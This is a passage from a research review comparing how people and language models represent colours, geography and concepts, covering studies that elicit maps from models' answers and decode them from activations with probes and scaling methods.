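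### Learning the names from the colours

Marmor's students knew colour words but had never seen colours, whereas the Moscow psychologists Izmailov and Sokolov, in *A Semantic Space of Color Names* (1992), began with colours and attached new words to them. They chose 20 three-letter strings that meant nothing to Russian speakers and asked two people to rate, from 0 to 9, how different the colours they stood for were. The strings had not yet been paired with colours, so the two people had no basis for their ratings. Distances on a two-dimensional map correlated with the ratings at only 0.64 and 0.66, and adding dimensions kept improving the fit, as it would with random numbers.

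The two people then learned to pair each string with a colour on a television screen, until they could name all 20 correctly. When they rated the strings again, without the colours, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.94. The strings formed four clusters, for violets, blues, greens and yellows-to-reds, with no order inside a cluster. After a second round of training a week later, the clusters spread into a circle, more clearly for one person than for the other. A third person, after five rounds, produced a circle with the colours in the same order as Newton's.

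Izmailov and Sokolov conclude that the meaning of ordinary colour names is mainly sensory. Their experiment shows that seeing colours is enough to produce the colour circle, but Marmor's best early-blind students learned it through conversation, so the shape of a map is poor evidence of where the knowledge came from. The clusters at the intermediate stage also appeared among Shepard and Cooper's blind participants, which suggests that someone with a coarse map may have learned part of the structure rather than hold a rival view of how colours relate.

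### One person, two maps

Shepard and Cooper found that people with normal vision judged colour names and colours similarly, and took this as evidence that both judgments come from one internal representation. Sayim, Jameson and colleagues (2005), in *Semantic and Perceptual Representations of Color*, argue that the colour-blind results count against this. They propose two representations, a shared one for words, learned from the culture, and a personal one for what each individual sees. They showed each of 52 people 70 sets of three colour words and the 70 matching sets of colour samples, drawn from 21 colours, and asked which item in each set was most different from the others.

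Each person's score measured how well their choices agreed with the pattern shared by the whole group, with 1 as the maximum. On colour words, four colour-blind men averaged 0.50 and men with normal vision averaged 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On colour samples, the colour-blind men averaged 0.37 and the others 0.71. Four people are too few to show that the groups are equal on words, but the drop on samples is large and fits what Shepard and Cooper found.

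Words and colours matched surprisingly loosely in women with normal vision, who picked the same odd one out in both versions only 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. Some of this mismatch is presumably noise, since few people would repeat all 70 choices if they took the same test twice. Some may come from the colour samples, because if "maroon" brings one shade to mind and the screen shows another, the two judgments can differ even in someone with a single, consistent idea of how colours relate. In another experiment, Sayim and colleagues had people name the same reddish tile twice within about three minutes, among different neighbouring tiles, and only 21% used the same name both times.

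The map that people's words produce also depends on the question they are asked. *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?* (2021) gave people with only two cone pigments pairs of basic colour names and asked how hard they found it to tell the named colours apart. Although they saw no colours in this task, their answers gave a map with only one dimension of hue, from blue to orange, and a second dimension from white to black. It closely resembled the map from a task in which they pointed to colours. Colour-blind people can therefore describe the public colour circle when asked how similar colours are, and their own vision when asked which colours they mix up. Someone who had asked only about similarity might have concluded that they couldn't put the map of their own vision into words, or that they were concealing it.

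Comparing two maps within a person is harder when the maps have no items in common. *Perceptual and semantic maps in individual humans share structural features* (2025) scaled 148 students' judgments of pulsed sounds and, separately, their judgments of meaning. Because no sound corresponds to a particular word, researchers can't use Procrustes alignment or RSA and can only compare overall features of the two maps. Some of these features were shared, as the title reports. This is evidence about how a person generally organises things, but much weaker evidence that two judgments rest on the same knowledge.

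### Answers worked out on request

Reno, Nevada, is northwest of San Diego, California, at nearly 120° west against San Diego's 117°, but most people asked for the direction from San Diego to Reno point northeast. Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported this error in *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (1978). Their participants drew a line on a circle with north at the top to show the direction from one city to another. Most also placed Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, when it is well to the south, according to Barbara Tversky's *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (1992). Researchers have since asked language models the San Diego question.

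Stevens and Coupe proposed that people store the direction between two places only if both lie in the same larger unit, such as a state. For places in different states, people infer the direction from the states' positions. Nevada is mostly east of California, so they wrongly infer that Reno is east of San Diego. On this account, a person could make this mistake even if they knew exactly where Reno is within Nevada and where San Diego is within California. Volunteers who learned artificial maps made the same kind of error, so it does not depend on anything specific to Nevada.

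Response times provide similar evidence. Barbara Tversky cites an experiment in which people judged which of two cities in North Dakota and Minnesota was further east or west. When the cities were in the same state, people were slower the closer together the cities were, as one would expect if they were comparing positions on a map. When the cities were in different states, people answered quickly regardless of distance, apparently because knowing the states was enough.

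The map can even change with an imagined viewpoint. In another study she describes, people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, judged the distances between American cities while imagining themselves on either the east or the west coast. They exaggerated the distances near the coast they imagined being on. The researchers had assigned the coasts at random, so the instruction must have caused the difference between the groups.

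Another explanation is that people do consult a stored map, but the map is distorted. In *Distortions in memory for maps* (1981), Barbara Tversky traced such errors to principles of normal perception. People tend to line up shapes, for instance, and so remember South America as lying more directly south of North America than it does. That would explain why North Americans put Miami east of Lima, although Miami is 3° farther west.

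Friedman and Brown (2000), in *Reasoning About Geography*, argue that few geographical errors come from distorted mental maps, because people mostly reason from whatever facts they have, many of which aren't spatial. Someone asked for the latitude of Athens might recall that Greece is warm, that warm countries tend to be near the equator, and that Europe is north of it. From these reasonable premises, they might settle on 15° north without consulting a mental map. The true figure is 38°.

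Researchers asked people to estimate the latitude or longitude of many individual cities, told them the true positions of a few, and asked again. If learning one city's position changes the estimates for others, the changes show which beliefs those estimates share. The changes revealed links between regions, and the estimates divided continents into subregions, which fits poorly with the idea that people shift each continent as one block. The same test would work on anything that can answer the questions and take in corrections.

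Someone who answers in this way may have no stored direction from San Diego to Reno and may work one out only when asked. The answer is sincere, and most people give the same wrong one, but it may not agree with the person's other answers. Barbara Tversky concludes that no single coherent map seems to capture what a person knows about a place. She adds that behaviour depends both on what people have stored and on what they do with it, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which of the two is distorted. This difficulty applies to all of these experiments.

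Ranking colour samples is also behaviour, so a colour-blind person's second map comes from a second set of answers, and any inner map has to be inferred from them. The human gaps are therefore most like gaps between a model's answers to two kinds of question. They show that sincere answers can disagree widely and systematically. A model's activations are a different kind of evidence, and these experiments had nothing like them to compare with what people said.

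## Maps built from what models say

Many researchers who have mapped language models used only the models' answers, as psychologists do. Some of these maps are remarkably good, but others change a lot when the question changes.

### Colours, notes and rocks

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical notes, consonants, tastes, loudnesses and timbres. The models received only text, such as a frequency for a note and, for a colour, a hex code, the six characters that specify it on a screen. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair.

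In the published version, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.84 for colours and 0.57 for consonants. The consonant figure is close to the correlation between two halves of the human group, which was only 0.63. The models did worse on taste and timbre, where the best correlations were 0.54 and 0.42, both from GPT-3.5. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the familiar colour wheel.

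For pitch, the models' similarity ratings fell as notes moved apart but jumped up again at 12 semitones, or one octave, an interval at which notes sound alike to Western listeners. MDS of GPT-3's ratings gave a spiral with one turn per octave. The researchers averaged the ratings of all pairs separated by the same interval before scaling, which makes any such shape more regular, so the jump at the octave is better evidence than the spiral. The jump does not seem to come from memorised tables of standard notes. When the researchers shifted the frequencies by a tenth of a semitone, so that they matched no standard note, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's.

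Colours raise a similar problem, since a model could calculate the distance between two hex codes without knowing how colours look. But GPT-4 still scored 0.79 when given colour names instead of codes, about the same as when given images of the colours (0.77). The models had evidently learned the colour circle from language, as Marmor's best early-blind students had.

The same model did less well when it had to name colours. Given 330 colours as hex codes and a list of 15 names, GPT-4 chose "turquoise" more often than any other name for 46 of the colours, while people did so for 15. Its naming also got worse when the researchers switched from hex codes to another standard colour notation, although its similarity ratings held up. So GPT-4 could correctly judge how similar two colours were and still name them wrongly.

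Researchers have since used similarity judgments to study how models represent smells, numbers and other things, as Ku and colleagues recount. In one of the larger recent studies, *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and other models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs from 1 to 9. They used the ratings to map the rocks in eight dimensions, as an earlier study had done with people's ratings, and aligned the model and human maps. GPT-4o's map matched the human one closely for lightness (0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86), but poorly for red against green (0.32).

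With ten dimensions instead of eight, the red–green correlation rose to 0.80. Extra dimensions always make alignment easier, but with 360 rocks, an increase this large is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o's ratings did contain the difference between reddish and greenish rocks, but an analyst who stopped at eight dimensions would have concluded that it was largely missing.

Changing the instructions mattered much less here. GPT-4o's first ratings were mostly low, so Sanders and colleagues wrote a second prompt that told it to use the middle of the scale. The new ratings were more spread out, but they correlated at 0.92 with the first set, and nonmetric MDS produced nearly identical maps from both.

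### Two distances between the same cities

Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, made maps of 93 US cities using answers from LLaMA-13B, an early open model. They obtained distances in two main ways. In one, the model completed sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is". In the other, it completed "Albany, New York is near" hundreds of times, and they counted how often each of the other cities came up, treating more frequent cities as closer.

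For each city in turn, they ran MDS, aligned the map to the true positions of the other 92 cities, and measured how far the remaining city was from its true position.

| Source of the distances | Mean error (km) |
|---|---|
| True distances | 190 |
| Distances the model stated | 347 |
| Completions of "near" | 751 |
| How often two cities share a sentence in web text | 1,237 |
| Random numbers | 1,440 |

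The model's stated distances correlated with the true ones at 0.92, and both of its maps were much better than one made by counting which cities appear together in text. Part of the remaining error comes from the method, because even a map made from the true distances put cities 190 km out of place. This is probably because the last step fitted the map to latitude and longitude using one scale for both, although a degree of longitude in the middle of the United States is only about three-quarters as long as a degree of latitude.

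The gap between 347 and 751 km is harder to interpret. It could mean that LLaMA held two different maps of the country, but an imprecise measurement of a single map could give the same result. Most cities rarely came up in the completions, so the counts were sparse, and taking one over the count was only a rough way to estimate distance.

The model's answers also depended on small details of the prompt's wording. When the prompt left out "New York", the places that LLaMA put near Albany clustered in two areas, one around Albany, New York, and the other around Albany, California. In a separate test, Bhandari and colleagues asked directly for the positions of 3,527 cities around the world. LLaMA-13B's average error was 864 km when the prompt used "geo-coordinates" and 386 km when it used "latitude and longitude". But the second wording produced usable answers for only 31% of cities, compared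 with 89% for the first. The error may be smaller only because the model gave no usable answer for the cities it would have placed least accurately.

### Land or water

An informal test from 2025 mapped the whole world without naming a single place. It took points on a grid of latitude and longitude, gave a model one point at a time in a fresh conversation, and asked for the single word "Land" or "Water". Where the probabilities of the two words were available, the colour of each point on the map came from

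$$\frac{p(\text{Land})}{p(\text{Land})+p(\text{Water})}$$

and otherwise from a few repeated answers. With points two degrees apart, one map takes about 16,200 questions.

The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with half a billion parameters, answered "Land" for every location. The 7-billion-parameter model produced smooth blobs of land roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Australia should be, and the best of the large models produced maps with recognisable coastlines. A model that had only memorised the coordinates of cities would show isolated specks of land around them instead of blobs.

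Readers of the results objected that a person may be able to sketch the world from memory and still not know what lies at 20° south, 45° east. The test requires a model to know where the continents are and to connect pairs of numbers with places. A good map is evidence that it can do both, but when the map is bad, it is unclear which of the two is missing.

Some of the errors clearly come from the numbers in the coordinates. One mid-sized Qwen model's map had a large cross along the lines where latitude and longitude are the same number. No feature of the Earth runs along those lines, so the cross must come from how the model handled a repeated number.

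In a more systematic test, Decoupes and Guille's *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (2026), 29 open models were asked for the coordinates of the 1,000 largest towns in France. The best, Mistral-Small-24B, was off by 87 km on average. Several Mistral and Llama models made an error similar to the previous one. They failed to write negative longitudes, which indicate places west of Greenwich. Their answers mirrored western France across the Greenwich meridian, which displaced the tip of Brittany, the westernmost part of the mainland, the most. A map of these answers would badly misplace Brest, although the model had the right number and omitted only the minus sign.

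Grids also work for places without official borders. Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*, divided the areas around the Alps, Kashmir and the Sahara, and all of California, into squares 20 km wide, with more than 50,000 for the Sahara. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash two questions about the centre of each square. One allowed only a yes or no (or "north" or "south" in California), and the other asked for a score from 0 to 1. The two answers can disagree without either being wrong, because a region like the Sahara fades out gradually and a yes-or-no question requires a sharp boundary. Karimi and colleagues conclude that models represent some regions much more coherently than others, and attribute this to uneven coverage in the training data.

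### Which way to Reno?

Asking for directions between named cities avoids coordinates. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 the San Diego question that Stevens and Coupe had asked people, along with 13 others. They asked each question ten times, in a fresh conversation each time, and requested only a direction such as "northwest". In seven of the questions, the positions of the states, countries or continents suggest the wrong answer. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time on those seven and 86% of the time on the rest. Overall it got 83 of 140 answers right, or 59% (the paper gives 55%, apparently from dividing by 150).

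The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten on the seven misleading questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Usual wrong answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego to Reno | Northwest | Northeast | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Wilmington to Philadelphia | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | Southeast | Northeast | 3 | 1 | 0 |
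| Portland to Toronto | Southeast | Northeast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monaco to Chicago | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most entries are 0 or 10, and the same is true of the other seven questions. The ten repetitions therefore add little information, and the sample for the comparison is effectively 14 questions. GPT-4's errors in the easier group all came from one question, New York to Quito, which it got wrong every time.

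The last three questions in the table also have a problem. Their "correct" answers come from comparing latitudes and longitudes, as on a flat map. But the shortest route from Portland, Oregon, to Toronto curves over the globe and starts about 12° north of due east, and the shortest routes from Monaco to Chicago and from Rome to Philadelphia both start northwest. By that standard, the models' usual answers were right. Without these three questions, GPT-4's score on the misleading ones rises to 23 out of 40, or 58%, which is still well below 86%, but the gap is only about half as large.

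Fulman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave the wrong direction from Portland to Toronto even after printing the correct coordinates of both cities. Toronto's latitude is lower, so comparing the coordinates would have given "southeast". GPT-4 most likely answered from the general association of Canada with north instead of using the coordinates, although it is conceivable that it was describing the curved great-circle route. Stevens and Coupe's volunteers seem to have done something similar with Nevada and California. Dishonesty is an unlikely explanation, because nothing in the question rewarded a wrong answer.

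GIScience Heidelberg's *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models* describes a follow-up that tested the same three models and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on ten such questions. The errors were again consistent. All four models are now old, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the city questions on current ones.

The most closely related newer evidence comes from tests in which a model reads a description of a scene and works out a direction within it. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2025), the four best models were all reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 came first, but no model was completely reliable. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) notes that large reasoning models have also struggled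 when the wording of the scenes changes.

The prompt supplies the layout in these tests, so they measure reasoning about directions more than knowledge of where places are. A current reasoning model could probably get the San Diego question right by recalling both longitudes and comparing them. If the same model gave a different answer when told to reply at once, a researcher would have to decide which of the two stated directions to put on the map.

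### Three tasks, one model

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested directly whether different questions lead to the same map. They chose 30 familiar things, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, and measured the distances among them in three ways:

- **Feature lists.** Belgian students listed properties of each thing, such as "has scales", and raters then checked every property against every thing. Things that shared more properties counted as closer.
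- **Triplet choices.** American volunteers saw a word and chose which of two others was more similar to it in meaning. An algorithm placed the words so that distances on the map predicted the choices.
- **Pair ratings.** Ten other Americans rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

GPT-3 did the same three tasks. The researchers then aligned the maps using the Procrustes method and measured how much of the variation in one map's distances another map accounted for.

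| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triplet choices | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and pair ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Triplet choices and pair ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable core of concepts that they use for many tasks, while a language model may have none. Because a word's activations depend on its context, the model may arrange the same concepts differently for a new task. This is close to the view that the model has no single belief.

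The figures could also mean simply that GPT-3 was poor at using the seven-point scale for rating pairs, which would be a failure of elicitation. Its pair ratings accounted for only 14% of the variation in the human triplet map. Its feature lists and triplet choices matched the human maps well, accounting for between 69% and 89% of the variation in each, and agreed with each other as well as people's triplet choices and pair ratings did.

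The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the model. The human ratings were averages over ten people, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual answers. Different people did each task, so the results show that people as a group share a structure, but not whether any one person would give the same map three times. Sayim and colleagues' volunteers often chose differently for words and for colours. Incoherent answers alone also do not distinguish models from people. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4's estimates for logically related events break the laws of probability in ways that resemble human errors.

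Within the feature task, the form of the question also mattered a lot. GPT-3's free lists linked things and features 786 times. When asked yes or no about every combination, it answered yes 7,845 times, about ten times as many. Some increase is natural, since nobody lists everything they know about a hammer. The map from the yes-or-no answers also matched people's map much better than the map from the free lists did, so using only the lists would have underestimated the model.

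Later work has addressed parts of this question. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 triplet choices on 128 everyday objects from each of 77 open models. Instruction-tuned models produced maps significantly closer to people's, while the number of parameters mattered little. But the study used only one task, so it can't show whether newer models have become more consistent across tasks. *From Associations to Activations* uses two tasks, forced choice and free association.

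Models may agree better with people when asked to explain their answers. Suresh and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning brought models' maps closer to people's, but made only some of the models more self-consistent. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences generally agreed better with people's after new instructions asked for a short justification with each rating.

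### Probabilities against answers

Researchers can also skip the question and look at which text a model finds more probable. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared this method with asking, using grammar in 101 languages. Their data consist of 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". The probability of a sentence $S$ made up of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so that

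$$\log P(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

In the direct test, a model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the other test, the researchers showed it both sentences and asked whether 1 or 2 was correct. The figures below are for the largest model in each family, averaged over all 101 languages.

| Model | Probabilities | Asked |
|---|---|---|
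| Llama 3, base | 81% | 55% |
| Llama 3, post-trained | 79% | 57% |
| Gemma 4, base | 86% | 84% |
| Gemma 4, post-trained | 76% | 82% |
| Average of six families, base | 82% | 70% |
| Average of six families, post-trained | 78% | 70% |

Base models also show the gap, and on average a larger one, so post-training that taught models to hide their knowledge of grammar cannot be the only cause. Chen and Jumelet also found that languages with a large gap in the base model tended to have a large one after post-training. The most natural explanation is that answering "1" or "2" is a skill separate from knowing the grammar. In the seven languages with the most text online, the gap for base versions of Google's Gemma 3 shrank from 47 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 7 at 27 billion.

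In the post-trained Gemma 4, the answers were more accurate than the probabilities, so it would be a mistake to treat the probabilities as the model's real view and the answers as a poor copy. Part of the reason may be that post-trained models received each sentence in chat format, as they normally receive text, and a bare sentence is unusual in a chat. The probabilities also depend on context. Adding a short phrase before each sentence that named its language, in that language, raised the average for base models from 82% to 84%.

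A model's stated belief about how things relate is therefore always an answer to a particular question in a particular format, and the choice of question and format affects any comparison with the model's activations. Suresh and colleagues made a map from GPT-3's internal word vectors. It shared 66% of its variation with the map from the yes-or-no feature questions, but at most about half with the maps from the other tasks. A researcher who had used only pair ratings would have found a wide gap between GPT-3's answers and its internal representations, but the gap would have been much narrower with the feature questions.

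## Maps decoded from models' activations

The same activations can give an accurate map or a poor one, depending on how a researcher reads them. The researcher can train a probe on the true coordinates of some places and use it to locate others, or can measure the distances between activations without any training.

### Trained and untrained readings

Most probes for location use ridge regression. If the table $A$ has one row of activations for each place and $Y$ has the true latitudes and longitudes, the researcher looks for the weights $W$ that minimise

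$$\|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

The left-hand term measures how far the predictions are from the true coordinates. The other term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best weights are

$$\hat W=(A^{\top}A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the probe explains for places not used to fit it. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average position scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

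Fitting the regression to real locations biases the decoded map towards the real one. If a model's internal map were three times too wide, the regression would correct for this with smaller east–west weights, and the decoded map would look right. If the activations contained accurate positions along with much else, the regression would use only what predicts the real map.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first reflects how much people write about a city as a holiday resort, and the second is its distance north of city A in hundreds of kilometres. City A is at (0, 0), B at (0, 5) and C, a resort, at (20, 2). A probe trained to predict location from the activations of enough other cities would ignore the first number and place C 200 km from A and B 500 km from A. But the activations of A and B are 5 apart, while those of A and C are about 20.1 apart. If the model says that B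 is nearer to A than C is, its answer contradicts the probe's map but agrees with a map based directly on the distances between activations, so the disagreement depends on which method is used to make the map.

Untrained distances have the opposite weakness. They can hide geography that is present, because they include every difference between two activations. Chen, Gan and colleagues used both methods on two small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, in *More than Correlation* (2023). The distances between countries' activations had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.21 with the real distances, but probes trained on the activations for cities produced a recognisable map of the world.

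A probe can also score highly on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, mainly studied vision models but first ran a simulation. They scrambled pairs of coordinates, fed them to a network with random, untrained weights, and trained a probe to recover the original coordinates. The probe was almost perfect once the network had about 100 units.

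They also recommend running the regression backwards, to predict the activations from the coordinates. The reverse $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the activations that depends linearly on the coordinates. With 1,024 units it was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for a network trained to keep the coordinates prominent, although ordinary probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from both. The random network had received the coordinates in its input, so the simulation doesn't show that a probe could locate Paris from an untrained language model's activations for the name.

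A method between the two uses only a few labelled examples, which gives researchers less room to impose the right answer. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) took the vectors that commercial services return for whole texts. They subtracted the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones, then ranked the other texts along the resulting direction. This recovered much of the order of US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, and a similar method recovered geographic order.

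### Places and dates in Llama-2

The best-known decoded map comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through Meta's Llama-2 models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained ridge probes at every layer. The table gives $R^2$ for the smallest and largest models.

| What the probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
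|---|---|---|
| Position of 39,585 places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Position of places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt also made little difference, whereas the coordinates that the older LLaMA-13B stated had changed a lot with the wording of the question. However, putting ten random tokens before a name made the predictions noticeably worse.

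Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe might produce a good map even if the model doesn't represent position. If the activations only recorded which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's average position and map every place in that country to it. The coordinates would then come entirely from the probe's training data.

To test this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time. They scored each prediction by the share of places predicted to be closer to the target's true location than the target itself was. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better. For Llama-2-70B, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe was trained without places in the target's country. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location, and note that a hierarchy of regions could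 produce the same result.

### Cities in the Atlantic

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected soon after the paper came out. Its map put many North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake he thought no sensible person would make. He accepted the correlations but argued that correlating cities with what people write about them "is no substitute for a map", and pointed out that researchers had been extracting geography from simple word statistics since at least 2009. Gurnee and Tegmark's paper at first described "literal world models", but the final version refers to the "basic ingredients of a world model".

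Marcus also quoted a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, which is to pick a city that the probe puts in the ocean and ask the model how far it is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the model uses the decoded map, its answer should contain the same error, but Davis was very confident that it would not.

Davis would probably win, but the result would be little evidence about whether the model has a map, because the probe may have misplaced the cities. When an activation contains little information about a place's position, regression predicts a position close to the average of all places. For a North American city, that average lies to the east, so the prediction can easily fall in the Atlantic. A model with an accurate internal map would then fail Davis's test. Experiments that change the activations are a better way to find out whether a model uses the information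 a probe decodes.

Davis also complained that longitude in the decoded map ran from −180 to 180 degrees without joining up. The gap came from the target Gurnee and Tegmark chose, and other targets are possible. Chen and colleagues trained a probe to minimise distance on a sphere, and their map separated China from Japan, which had overlapped when they used ordinary squared error.

In the short post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained a probe on Llama-3-8B's activations to predict each place's position in three dimensions. The average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured straight through the Earth. But he had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model named the wrong country when asked where they were. Removing them made the globe tidier, but it also excluded the places where the model's answers and its activations were most likely to disagree.

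A flat map and a globe can both be decoded with linear probes, so success with one doesn't show that the activations have that shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare candidate shapes directly. For each shape they compute the ideal distance $d_{ij}$ between every two items, and then find the linear projection $W$ of the activations $x_i$ that minimises

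$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2-d_{ij}^2\Big)^2$$

For dates, let $\delta$ be the gap between two days as a fraction of a year. On a straight line the ideal distance is $\delta$, so 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as possible. On a circle the ideal distance is $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta,1-\delta))$, so 1 January is close to 31 December and farthest from early July. The best shape is the one with the lowest stress on items left out of the fitting.

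In all three models tested, a sphere fitted the cities better than a cylinder, distances along the Earth's surface or a flat map, which fitted worst. In Llama-3.2-3B the sphere scored 2.29 and the flat map 1.93, where higher means a better fit. This is better evidence for a globe than one successful probe, but supervised MDS still takes its distances from the real world. If a model's map were distorted in some other way, the method would show a poor fit but not the distorted map, unless the researcher had included that shape in the test.

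The best-fitting shape also depended on the question. Tiblias and colleagues gave models the birthdays of three people and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt. The activations formed a circle when the question was about the order of the dates, and separate clusters when it was about who was born in a particular season. Changing the question therefore changes the internal geometry as well as the answer, at least when researchers read the activations after the question.

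### How much comes from word associations

Static word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that often occur near it. Nothing processes the words in context, so if these vectors produce the same map, decoding the map from a language model is weak evidence that the model has built its own. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had already found only limited geographic information in early language models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested static embeddings on the same places Gurnee and Tegmark used.

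He averaged the static vectors of the words in each place name and trained the same kind of probe. $R^2$ for the coordinates was between 0.50 and 0.59, depending on the embedding, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for Llama-2. For the year of death of historical figures, $R^2$ was between 0.42 and 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84.

The associations behind these scores can be indirect. Names of places farther east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places farther west had vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue". These words reflect who writes about a place but don't describe its longitude.

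Llama-2 clearly did better, so Barenholtz looked at where its advantage came from. He calculated that guessing the average position of the places in the correct country would give an $R^2$ of 0.96. That is higher than Llama-2-70B's 0.91, so a model could reach 0.91 without knowing where anything lies within a country. When he replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with its average prediction for the correct country, $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to about 0.93. Most of the model's advantage thus came from putting places in the right country, and its geography within countries was too rough to help the score.

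Static vectors are at a disadvantage with place names because "Albany" has the same vector whether it means the city in New York or the one in California. Barenholtz therefore also tested vectors trained on Wikipedia that each represent a particular place rather than a word. The table covers the places that have such a vector. The within-country column shows how well the predictions ordered places inside the same country, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

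| Source of the map | $R^2$ (latitude, longitude) | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Static vectors for each place | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km |

Barenholtz emphasises that the static vectors for places match Pythia on $R^2$, but their median error is twice as large. A few very large errors lower $R^2$ a lot, so Pythia's predictions must usually be much closer and occasionally far off. The comparison also favours the static vectors because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place, which Pythia had to infer from the name.

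Another of his results suggests that the activations contain more local geography than the first probe found. He removed everything from Llama-2's activations that country membership could predict linearly, and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe was useless for locating places in the world, but its correlation with true latitude within countries was 0.55, up from 0.35 (on a slightly larger set of places than in the table). Separating countries had improved the first probe's fit most, so the regression gave little weight to finer differences. Removing what static vectors could predict lowered the correlation to 0.46, so they accounted for only part of this local ordering.

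When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, every probe did worse on the missing continent than guessing the average position would have. This was a much harder test than leaving out one country. With the Americas left out, for example, the probe had hardly any examples from that side of the world to learn from, so the failure is evidence of the probe's limits at least as much as the model's.

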